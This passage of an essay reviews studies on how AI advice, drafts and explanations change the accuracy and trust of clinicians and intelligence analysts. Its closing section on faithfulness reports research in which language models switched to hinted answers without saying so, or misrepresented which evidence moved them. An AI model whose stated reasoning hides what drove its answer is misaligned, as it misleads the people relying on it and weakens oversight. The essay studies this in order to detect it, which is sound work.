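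WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that a clinician named Njeri credited the tool with catching a child's condition, which a specialist later confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

### When the judge has also seen the patient

Notes can improve without decisions improving. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers examined patients, drafted care plans, read an LLM's comments and revised the plans if they wished. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which.

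The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41 per cent of the plans, the tests in 33 per cent and the prescriptions in 54 per cent. They overwhelmingly found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read only the written records also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

The results for laboratory tests were similar. The comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order anaemia and urinary infection tests that came back negative. The comments did not significantly raise the number of cases detected.

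The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. On tests and prescriptions, a recommendation was about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it, and the health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that moved the plan closer. If recommendations are equally likely to help or harm, and the person drafting the plan picks among them almost at random, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. This directly challenges Rieber's argument that experts can simply discard bad comments, although intelligence analysts usually know far more about their subject than these health workers did about medicine.

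The LLM could base its comments only on what the health worker had written. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its comments improved. But the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was just part of the problem.

The study doesn't refute the one at Penda. The Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's officers, and in 77 per cent of cases they would normally have referred the patient to a physician. The LLM commented on every plan, while AI Consult interrupted only for serious problems. Penda had also spent months adjusting AI Consult and coaching its users. The on-site physicians could also be wrong. But the Nigerian results are a good reason to distrust evaluations in which the judges see only the text, such as REASON's final exam, where raters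 score finished reports.

### SmartBook's situation reports

*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reverses the roles. Its AI system drafts situation reports, which summarise a developing crisis for the people responding to it, and an analyst then revises them.

SmartBook groups news articles into major events within two-week periods and gives each event a chapter. GPT-4 writes questions about the event, such as what motivated an attack, to serve as section headings. A smaller model finds passages in the articles that seem to answer each question, another checks them, and GPT-4 summarises the best five with citations. Gangi Reddy and colleagues compare this with an office in which a senior analyst sets the questions and a junior one gathers the information. SmartBook does both jobs, so it determines the report's topics as well as its content.

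Ten military personnel with one to ten years of experience writing intelligence reports tried the system on news about the war in Ukraine. All ten agreed that it would help analysts produce situation reports, and eight considered its information accurate and reliable. They checked its sources thoroughly at first, but less as they became used to it. Three saw a need for further research before trusting it, and three did not. The participants explored finished reports and answered questions about them, so the study measured their opinions and not the accuracy of their work.

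In a separate test, one expert with ten years in intelligence analysis edited 94 of SmartBook's summaries until they met professional standards. The expert left 15 per cent of them unchanged. Insertions amounted to 49.6 per cent of the text and deletions to 2.3 per cent. The most common fault was incompleteness, which affected more than half of the faulty summaries, while 18.6 per cent contained inaccurate information.

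In one joint explanation, SmartBook's summary described Russia's growing use of kamikaze drones as a response to fast-moving Ukrainian attacks. The expert kept that explanation and added another, that Russia might be running short of long-range missiles. A reader of the unedited summary would have had no sign of this second hypothesis.

Citations made the drafts look more reliable than they were. Ninety-seven per cent of the sentences had a citation, but an automatic check found that the cited passages fully supported only about 69 per cent. The checking program makes mistakes, so the true figure may be higher or lower. Still, a reader who stops opening the links after the first few support their claims will miss some unsupported ones.

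The editing test had only one editor and no comparison with an analyst who wrote from scratch, so it can't show whether SmartBook saves time or leads to better reports. Current models would probably write fuller and more accurate summaries than GPT-4 did, but it is less clear that they would choose better questions. If a model headed a section on the convoy "How does this year's exercise differ from earlier ones?", the analyst could correct every sentence in that section and still never consider an attack.

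### AI drafts in medicine

Medicine uses the same arrangement for radiology reports, which an AI drafts and a physician revises. In Google's g-AMIE study, physicians edited and approved case summaries that an AI had written.

Such a draft can make a finding easy to miss, as the breathless patient's X-ray shows. Suppose the model writes, "Hazy opacity in the lower right lung, consistent with pneumonia." The radiologist compares this sentence with the image, finds that it is true and signs the report. The draft doesn't mention the size of the heart, so nothing in it prompts the radiologist to check. Everything in the signed report is true, but it omits the enlarged heart, which is a sign of heart failure.

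Omissions are harder to spot in a written report than in the AI-drawn outlines used in radiotherapy. An outline is laid over the scan, so gaps in it are visible, but nothing in a report's text marks where a sentence is missing.

### What the CIA has announced

The CIA plans to use AI to draft and review analysis. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. These coworkers will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, according to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis expects them in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Officers are to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

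Ellis also said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor describes the report as written without human involvement, but GovExec says only that AI generated it, which could also describe a draft that an analyst had checked and corrected.

Ellis's speech described plans and one event. It is evidence that analysts will soon work in these ways, but not that they will do so well. Ellis gave no figures for accuracy, time saved or errors found, and the agency's count of more than 300 AI projects in the previous year doesn't measure their results.

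Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence report. An analyst who opens a draft that already contains "We assess with moderate confidence that the column is there for an exercise" can no longer form a first judgment independently. If the same model then checks the finished text against the standards, it is partly checking text it wrote, and it may well miss weaknesses it introduced.

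### Anchoring, omissions and effort

Whoever revises a draft is likely to anchor on it, meaning that their judgement shifts towards the draft's conclusion. When the expert writes first, the model may copy the expert's view, as models did in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. A reviewing model may therefore be better at strengthening the argument that the column is there for an exercise than at suggesting another explanation. REASON's explicit requirement for contrary evidence should reduce this problem.

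When the model writes first, the expert may anchor on the draft, though probably less so if they record their own judgement before opening it. The expert in the SmartBook test deleted little, which could mean that the drafts were sound or that the expert accepted too much. Finding out which would require a second analyst to answer the same questions without seeing a draft.

Anchoring matters most for omissions, because a reviser has to think of what the draft leaves out. Suppose ten considerations bear on the convoy. Working alone, the analyst would think of eight and the model of seven, and each is equally likely to think of any of them. If the reviser searched as thoroughly as someone starting afresh, the finished report would contain 9.4 considerations on average, whoever wrote the draft. Now suppose that reading a draft halves the reviser's chance of thinking of anything missing from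 it:

$$\text{analyst drafts: } 8 + 2 \times 0.35 = 8.7 \qquad \text{model drafts: } 7 + 3 \times 0.4 = 8.2$$

An analyst who starts from the model's draft ends up with hardly more than the eight considerations they would have found alone. If the analyst and the model anchor equally strongly on each other's drafts, whichever finds more alone should write first. Here that is the analyst, but it would be the model once the model found more. The trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the AI alone did best, did not settle which order was better.

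Experts and models also differ in which omissions they can detect. AI Consult reduced errors most in history-taking, where a model can detect that a note lacks something most notes contain. It could prompt the clinician to check whether the breathless patient takes any regular medicines, and the clinician might then learn about the missed tablets from the patient's daughter. An analyst's report has fewer standard sections, so a missing consideration is harder to detect. An analyst revising a model's draft can add a source's history, but may not know about the one relevant article that the model left out from the thousands it searched.

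Responding to the AI's comments adds to the expert's work of writing the draft. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the difference was largest where the tool ran most often. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may not be inevitable. An intelligence analyst would probably spend longer on each comment than a clinical officer, because checking a comment about overlooked evidence requires reading another report and judging its source.

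Whether a model's draft saves an expert time depends on how much of it the expert checks. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a 20-sentence report. If a model writes the draft, the analyst needs 40 minutes to check every sentence against its source, at two minutes each, and another 25 to add missing material. The total is 65 minutes, so the draft saves time only if the analyst skips some of the checks.

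## How explanations change experts' accuracy and trust

Experts who cannot check every statement in an AI's output need a way to decide which ones to check, and explanations are meant to help. If a system shows why it ranked pneumonia first for a breathless patient, the clinician should be able to accept the ranking when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. But an explanation can also make the answer more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong.

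A single accuracy figure mixes these effects. If the model is right in a share $q$ of cases, an explanation changes the user's accuracy by

$$\Delta = q \cdot \Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-q) \cdot \Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ is the change in accuracy on cases the model gets right, and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is the change on cases it gets wrong. An explanation that only persuades makes $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ positive and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ negative. If the model is usually right, the total can still be positive, so an experiment may find a gain even though participants have become worse at catching the model's mistakes.

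### Four kinds of explanation for skin diagnoses

Xu, Hu and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Participants saw a classifier's diagnosis of a skin image and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons. The paragraphs were written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. They gave reasons for the classifier's diagnosis but didn't describe how the classifier had produced it.

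In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas or harmless. Each person saw 12 images, and the classifier labelled 10 of them correctly. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| What lay people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
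| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With an LLM's reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM's reasons helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points in the first case and cost 6.5 in the second. They therefore improve accuracy only if

$$4.8\,q > 6.5\,(1-q)$$

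This holds when the model is right in more than about 58 per cent of cases, assuming people would rely just as much on a less accurate model. Most models in use would exceed that accuracy on average, but they may fall below it for a rare disease or an unusual patient, and users often can't recognise such cases.

Lay people were poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated the explanations' quality. When the AI was right, people benefited more from GPT-4V's paragraphs than from the other explanations, most noticeably where the dermatologists' ratings were low. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so an untrained reader had little reason to object.

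### Why the bare diagnosis helped physicians most

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, with no list to choose from. The AI was right about 80 per cent of the time. The physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5 per cent of cases without the AI and in about 33 per cent with it.

A diagnosis without an explanation raised the experts' accuracy by 25.8 points, while one with the LLM's reasons raised it by only 17.7, the smallest gain of the four types of advice. When the AI was wrong, its advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

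In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation for the difference, which is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against their training, while lay people use those reasons to form an opinion. Results from 320 medical students support this, because they did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more than the physicians did.

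This account explains why physicians might resist bad advice, but it doesn't fully explain why they did best without reasons. Since wrong advice made so little difference to them, the advantage of showing only the diagnosis must come almost entirely from cases in which the AI was right. Physicians who read the LLM's reasons seem to have adopted correct advice less often, perhaps because a paragraph of reasons gives an expert more to object to than a diagnosis alone. The advantage may also be due to chance, since the 8.1-point gap between the two formats was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). It is therefore weak grounds for removing explanations from a clinic's software.

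The physicians' resistance to the AI's errors is also less impressive than it sounds, because they were right only 11.5 per cent of the time to begin with and had little accuracy to lose. If they had copied the AI's answer every time, they would have scored about 80 per cent, so their larger problem was using too little of its advice, as it was for the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues. The physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in about 60 per cent of cases, which suggests that many listed the AI's answer without putting it first. They also had only an image to work from, whereas in a consultation the patient's history would give them more ways to catch a mistake.

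### The cost of seeing the AI first

In each experiment, half the participants worked human-first and half AI-first. The AI-first group then answered again with the diagnosis hidden, so everyone made two decisions. The order had no clear effect on final accuracy, which differed by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference either.

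Xu and colleagues did find signs that the order changed how people used the AI. They called a participant deferential if they were correct only in cases where the AI was also correct. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that read the LLM's reasons. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as a weak point in the protection that expertise provides.

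There is little evidence for that weak point. With 153 physicians divided among four formats and two orders, each group had about 19, so an increase of 19 percentage points amounts to roughly four people. The label is also a doubtful measure of deference. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have a 78 per cent chance of missing both cases that the AI got wrong, and would then usually be labelled deferential. For the same reason, the definition partly accounts for the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with.

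Recording one's own judgement before seeing advice is still sensible, but it may make good advice less helpful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy if clinicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect later.

### Heat maps in radiology

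Earlier experiments on heat maps appear to have conflicting results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 American radiologists whether 50 chest X-rays showed lung lesions. All of them saw the AI's score for each image, and some also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy was 83.8 per cent with heat maps and 79.1 per cent without. This measure is the average of the share of images with lesions and the share of images without lesions that a radiologist classified correctly.

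Both groups found 90.4 per cent of the images with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. By implication, radiologists with heat maps correctly identified about 77 per cent of the clear X-rays, and those without identified about 68 per cent.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) found that heat maps showing which parts of an image an AI model relied on did not reliably alert clinicians to the model's bias. The trial gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage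 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, but chance could explain the difference between those two drops.

The disagreement largely disappears when the results for correct and incorrect advice are considered separately. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heat maps followed correct advice more often, but they overruled 50.8 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 57.7 per cent for those without heat maps. Heat maps did not clearly help clinicians catch errors in either study. They mainly made clinicians more willing to accept the AI's answer, which helps when the answer is usually right.

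Senoner and colleagues ran the same comparison at a Siemens factory, where 48 workers inspected images of electronic products for defects. There, heat maps did help people catch the AI's mistakes. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9 per cent of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 per cent for workers without them. A likely reason is that the workers also had a picture of a faultless product. If the heat map highlighted a supposedly missing component, they could check by comparing the two pictures. By contrast, a faint shadow on a lung often remains ambiguous even after the radiologist has looked where the heat map points.

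Studies that report only overall results are less informative. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with using AI without explanations. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasing amounts of information about an AI's reading of breast scans, from a diagnosis alone to probabilities and the likely position of a tumour. More information did not always improve trust or accuracy. But the clinicians all received it in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have obscured the explanations' effect.

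### Lists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer and colleagues compared explanation formats for an LLM that both diagnoses and explains. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

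Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher than in the control group for those who saw a single diagnosis and 2.5 points higher for those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, but either gain could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians recognise when the model is wrong.

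The step-by-step group outperformed the list group by 9.7 points, but the experiment doesn't establish that the reasons themselves caused the difference, because the format also changed how often GPT-4 was right. Its diagnosis was correct in 80 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasons and in 75 per cent with the single diagnosis. With the list, the first entry was correct in only 65 per cent, 15 points below the step-by-step format.

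Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this with a regression that took account of whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct, and the step-by-step format still had an advantage. But the advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasons, 95.8 per cent with the list, 89.6 per cent with the single diagnosis and 77.6 per cent without AI. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed whether GPT-4 was right, so it may underestimate the format's effect on radiologists.

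How often experts followed the AI is more informative. Where the table gives a range for the radiologists in this study, the rate depended on whether the accompanying reasons were correct.

| Users and explanation | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Factory workers, heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists (Senoner), score only | 72.4% | 42.3% |
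| Radiologists (Senoner), heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% |
| Radiologists (Spitzer), single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Radiologists (Spitzer), list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Radiologists (Spitzer), step by step | 91–94% | 30% |

An explanation improves appropriate reliance if it widens the gap between the two columns. Heat maps widened it by about 16 points for the factory workers, but by only 3 for the radiologists. Radiologists accepted wrong advice far less often with step-by-step reasons than with the list, but about as often as with the single diagnosis. They also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the step-by-step reasons contained errors (94.0 per cent) than when they did not (90.8 per cent), which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had been checking the reasons closely.

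The ranked list of five diagnoses gives the most cause for concern in these figures, although it might seem the safest format because clinicians already work with a differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list makes the set of possibilities look complete, which discourages radiologists from considering a diagnosis that isn't on it. However, the cases in which the AI was wrong also differed between formats, and some of the errors shown to the list group may have been harder to recognise.

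### Reasons that crowd out private knowledge

Knowledge that the model lacks, such as the news of the missed heart tablets, helps only if the expert uses it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people use such knowledge less. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers, who saw each candidate's ratings for education and experience and decided whether to hire them. After 20 decisions, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The participants knew that the AI never had this rating.

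All participants decided before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the results after they received the extra rating.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
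| Short | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants' private knowledge improved their accuracy by about a sixth less when they saw the AI's long reasoning. The short version raised their agreement with the AI almost as much, so shortening the text did not solve the problem. The gain may have been smaller partly because people who saw the reasoning were already modestly more accurate before they received the extra rating. Still, they moved closer to the AI's judgment even though they knew it lacked the most important fact.

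This result may not apply to experts' work, because the participants were not experts and a rating from 1 to 5 is easier to ignore than a daughter's account of her mother's illness. Chen and colleagues point out that experts may rely more firmly on what they know, or may be more impressed by reasoning in the language of their own field. If the effect does occur in experts, it is especially harmful to joint explanations, because experts would give too little weight to the information that the model could not have supplied. Writing down the missed tablets before reading the model's reasons would keep them on record, but the clinician may still give them too little weight, since the people in this experiment had also committed to an answer first.

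### Criminal intelligence analysts and the Pan system

*The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) is one of the few sources of direct evidence on analysts. Its participants were ten analysts from the British police, National Crime Agency, armed forces and prison service. They used Pan, a system that answers typed questions by searching a network of people, phones, vehicles and organisations. Their task was to work out who owned a phone that had sent a known criminal the message "I'll buy the gun."

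All ten analysts could see a diagram of the data behind each answer. Five could also read a description of what each search was designed to do and where it stopped. Pan's search for connections covered chains of at most three links, so it could miss longer ones. One analyst with the descriptions first assumed that no path existed because Pan had found none, but corrected the mistake after reading about the limit. An analyst without them dismissed one person as a "red herring" after overlooking other connections that the search had not returned.

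Hepenstal and colleagues classified what the analysts said as they worked. Analysts who had the descriptions made more remarks showing that they understood the system (p = 0.042) and fewer showing that they misunderstood it (p = 0.005). They also had fewer pauses of more than three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). Their understanding of the case was not measurably better (p = 0.485), and analysts in both groups reached plausible hypotheses that the data supported.

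The descriptions therefore helped the analysts understand the tool and probably work faster, but the experiment could not show whether they improved the analysts' conclusions, because the case had no confirmed answer. People who have just read a description of a search are also more likely to talk about it, which could explain some of the difference in the analysts' remarks. One researcher operated Pan for every analyst and knew who had the descriptions.

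Ten people are also too few to detect even a large benefit. Suppose four of the five analysts with the descriptions had named the right suspect, and two of the five without them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of the descriptions about one time in four. The study is more useful for the kind of explanation it tested. Pan's descriptions covered what the system had not searched, which an analyst needs to know to notice an omission, rather than giving reasons for an answer.

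### Cadets and soldiers

Larger military studies have measured how people respond to AI advice, although on narrower tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets a task that resembles imagery analysis. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

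Cadets followed wrong AI advice in about 8 per cent of the easier trials in which they received it, compared with 18 per cent for people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test three years earlier. These figures are adjusted for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent) as when they read that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the other group responded about equally to both descriptions. The study did not vary explanations of individual answers, but it suggests that trained users can make sensible use of a statement about how well a system has been tested.

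Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did, in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably much too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change.

Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, highlighted *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that more detailed information eliminated the difference.

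Approving a strike means deciding whether to act on intelligence, which analysts do not usually do. The decision also has no correct answer to score the soldiers against, so the study can show that detail made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendation, but not whether they should have accepted it. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. The soldiers approved fewer strikes when an AI recommended them than when an officer did, but they may still have approved too many in both cases.

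### Why stated trust is a poor guide to accuracy

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking users how much they trust the system or how helpful they find it. These answers are easy to collect, even when nobody ever learns the right conclusion. But trust can rise for both right and wrong advice, and a questionnaire doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Suppose an explanation raises the rate at which a clinician follows right advice from 80 to 90 per cent, and wrong advice from 40 to 60 per cent. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the change in accuracy with a model that is right in 85 per cent of cases is

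$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 20 = +5.5 \text{ points}$$

With a model that is right in 60 per cent of cases, it is −2 points. The clinician could honestly report the same increase in trust in both hospitals.

In several experiments, participants' opinions and confidence did not match their performance. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues found all the formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, heat maps and the LLM's reasons significantly raised physicians' confidence. The diagnosis alone did not, but it improved accuracy the most. The cadets and the comparison group had almost identical scores for trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The Nigerian health workers praised an LLM's comments, but their praise was a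 poor guide to whether their care plans had improved.

Confidence in a particular answer can be more useful than trust in the system. Without AI, the physicians' confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but with the LLM's reasons, the correlation rose to 0.49. A clinic could then send cases to a second reader when the physician is unsure. However, the same kind of explanation made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong, so a clinic would have to test this on its own staff.

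### What could reconcile the results

Most of these findings are consistent with each other if an explanation both persuades users and gives them something to check. Persuasion makes users follow advice more often whether it is right or wrong, while checking makes them follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. The balance between the two effects would then depend on who reads the explanation, what it refers to, how it is written and how often the model is right.

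The relevant expertise is the ability to test the particular reasons an explanation gives. A physician can do this for a skin image better than a lay person can. An analyst who knows every human source on the border but has never studied satellite images can test a system's explanation of its reading of the convoy no better than a lay person could. Even an expert needs something independent to compare the reasons with, as the factory workers had because they knew what a faultless product looked like.

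The format of an explanation affects how much it helps experts check an answer and how much it persuades them. A fluent argument for one answer is persuasive, and a list of five answers can make other possibilities seem ruled out. A description of what the system searched is less persuasive because it doesn't argue for any answer. Lists of evidence without a recommendation are another attempt to give experts material for checking without persuading them.

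How much harm it does to persuade experts to follow a model depends on the model's accuracy. As models improve, experts gain more accuracy just by following them more often, so experiments are more likely to find that explanations help. The remaining mistakes may become harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people followed an aid's mistakes more often when the aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The medical experiments with LLM explanations used models from the GPT-4 generation. Newer models are right more often and probably write more convincing reasons, so their explanations could help experts more or less than those experiments found.

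This account was devised after the results were known, and no experiment here varied all of these conditions at once, so it still needs its own test. If it is right, the convoy analyst would gain more from a note that the model had compared six autumns of images and had no access to reports from human sources than from a polished paragraph explaining why the column looks like an exercise. The account also implies a limit that the medical studies could not reveal. If an adversary has staged the autumn routine, the analyst who checks the images will find every feature the model cites, which will make a false explanation more convincing.

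## Checking a joint explanation

Confirming the features listed in a model's explanation is only part of a check. A true observation can fit several hypotheses equally well, and a good argument may have played no part in producing the model's answer. A checker can ask five questions about a joint explanation, starting with the one that is usually easiest to answer.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the cited source support the claim? | Open the source, find the passage and compare it with the sentence |
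| Does the evidence favour this hypothesis over its rivals? | Estimate how probable each item in the case file is under every hypothesis, including items the explanation omits |
| Did the stated reasons produce the model's answer? | Change one input at a time, run the model again and see whether its answer moves |
| Which parts came from the expert and which from the model? | Compare the text with what each side recorded beforehand |
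| Does the stated confidence match outcomes? | Collect earlier judgements made with the same confidence and count how many were right |

Suppose an analyst and an LLM produce this assessment of the convoy:

> The column is very likely (85 per cent) there for an exercise. It closely resembles the columns of the last six autumns, and the images show no field hospital. A human source and a newspaper both confirm that the army has scheduled an exercise. The analyst and the model reached this judgement independently.

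### Sources and rival hypotheses

The checker opens the newspaper article and finds that it quotes an unnamed official who "expects manoeuvres this season". That is weaker than confirming a scheduled exercise. The files also show that the official is the human source, who has passed on planted stories before. The article and the human source therefore count as only one confirmation, which is worth little.

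A summary can also add interpretation that is not in its source. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst, imagines a surveillance team that sees a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. A summary that the suspect drove "evasively" turns these facts into a claim about intent. McMahon wants AI tools to give the observed facts first and then cite a basis for any interpretation.

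Counting citations does not reveal such faults. In SmartBook's drafts, for example, some sentences had citations but were unsupported. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies on using AI to analyse public information and investigate cyberattacks. More than twenty listed hallucination (the invention of false content) as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurred in a system built for this work.

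That system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and retrieved documents before answering. Its citations were accurate 96 per cent of the time, and its hallucination rate was 4 per cent. The test used a private, curated collection, so the system would probably do worse on messier material, though newer models may do better. At 96 per cent accuracy, a report with 20 citations has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one inaccurate citation, if errors are independent.

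Next, the checker compares the hypotheses using the probabilities from the earlier evidence table for the convoy. The similarity to earlier autumns and the absence of a field hospital raise the probability of an exercise from 60 to 86 per cent, so the stated 85 per cent fits the evidence the assessment cites.

But the case file also contains images of fuel trucks arriving, which are eight times as likely under an attack as under an exercise. Including them lowers the probability of an exercise to 55 per cent and raises the probability of an attack to 36 per cent. A checker who read only the assessment would have missed this, because it doesn't mention fuel.

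### Testing whether the reasons produced the answer

To test whether an explanation is faithful, the checker changes one factor in the input and runs the model again. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its answer with the full input, and $p(x_{-j})$ is the probability after factor $j$ has changed, the factor's effect is

$$\Delta_j = p(x) - p(x_{-j})$$

An explanation is unfaithful if it presents a factor with almost no effect as important, or omits a factor with a large effect. Here are some invented results for the convoy.

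| Change to the input | Did the assessment cite this factor? | Model's probability of an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 85% |
| Remove the images from earlier autumns | Yes | 81% |
| Remove the newspaper article | Yes | 84% |
| Remove the analyst's note, which mentions "the usual exercise" | No | 70% |
| Rename the image folder from "Autumn exercise" to "Column" | No | 62% |

The model relied more on a folder name than on the six autumns of images. Someone had typed the name before the analysis began, so the model's output partly repeated an assumption.

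The test can mislead in several ways. An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so each version needs many runs. The change should leave everything else intact, because a model may react to an odd gap in the file instead of the missing fact. Two factors can also overlap. If the article and the human source's report contain the same claim, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer a lot. Testing combinations of factors solves this but takes longer, since ten factors make 45 pairs.

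Experiments have found that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful. Both models are now old, and current models may have different rates.

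In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with medical questions. They used a second LLM to alter individual facts in a question and measured how far each change moved the answer. Some explanations misrepresented which evidence had influenced the model.

Lopez and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to measure a clinician's influence, but the experiments also, in effect, tested faithfulness in diagnosis. When the prompt included an expert's list, the models' supposedly independent answers moved closer to it. A clinician who believed the answers were independent would have been wrong about where they came from.

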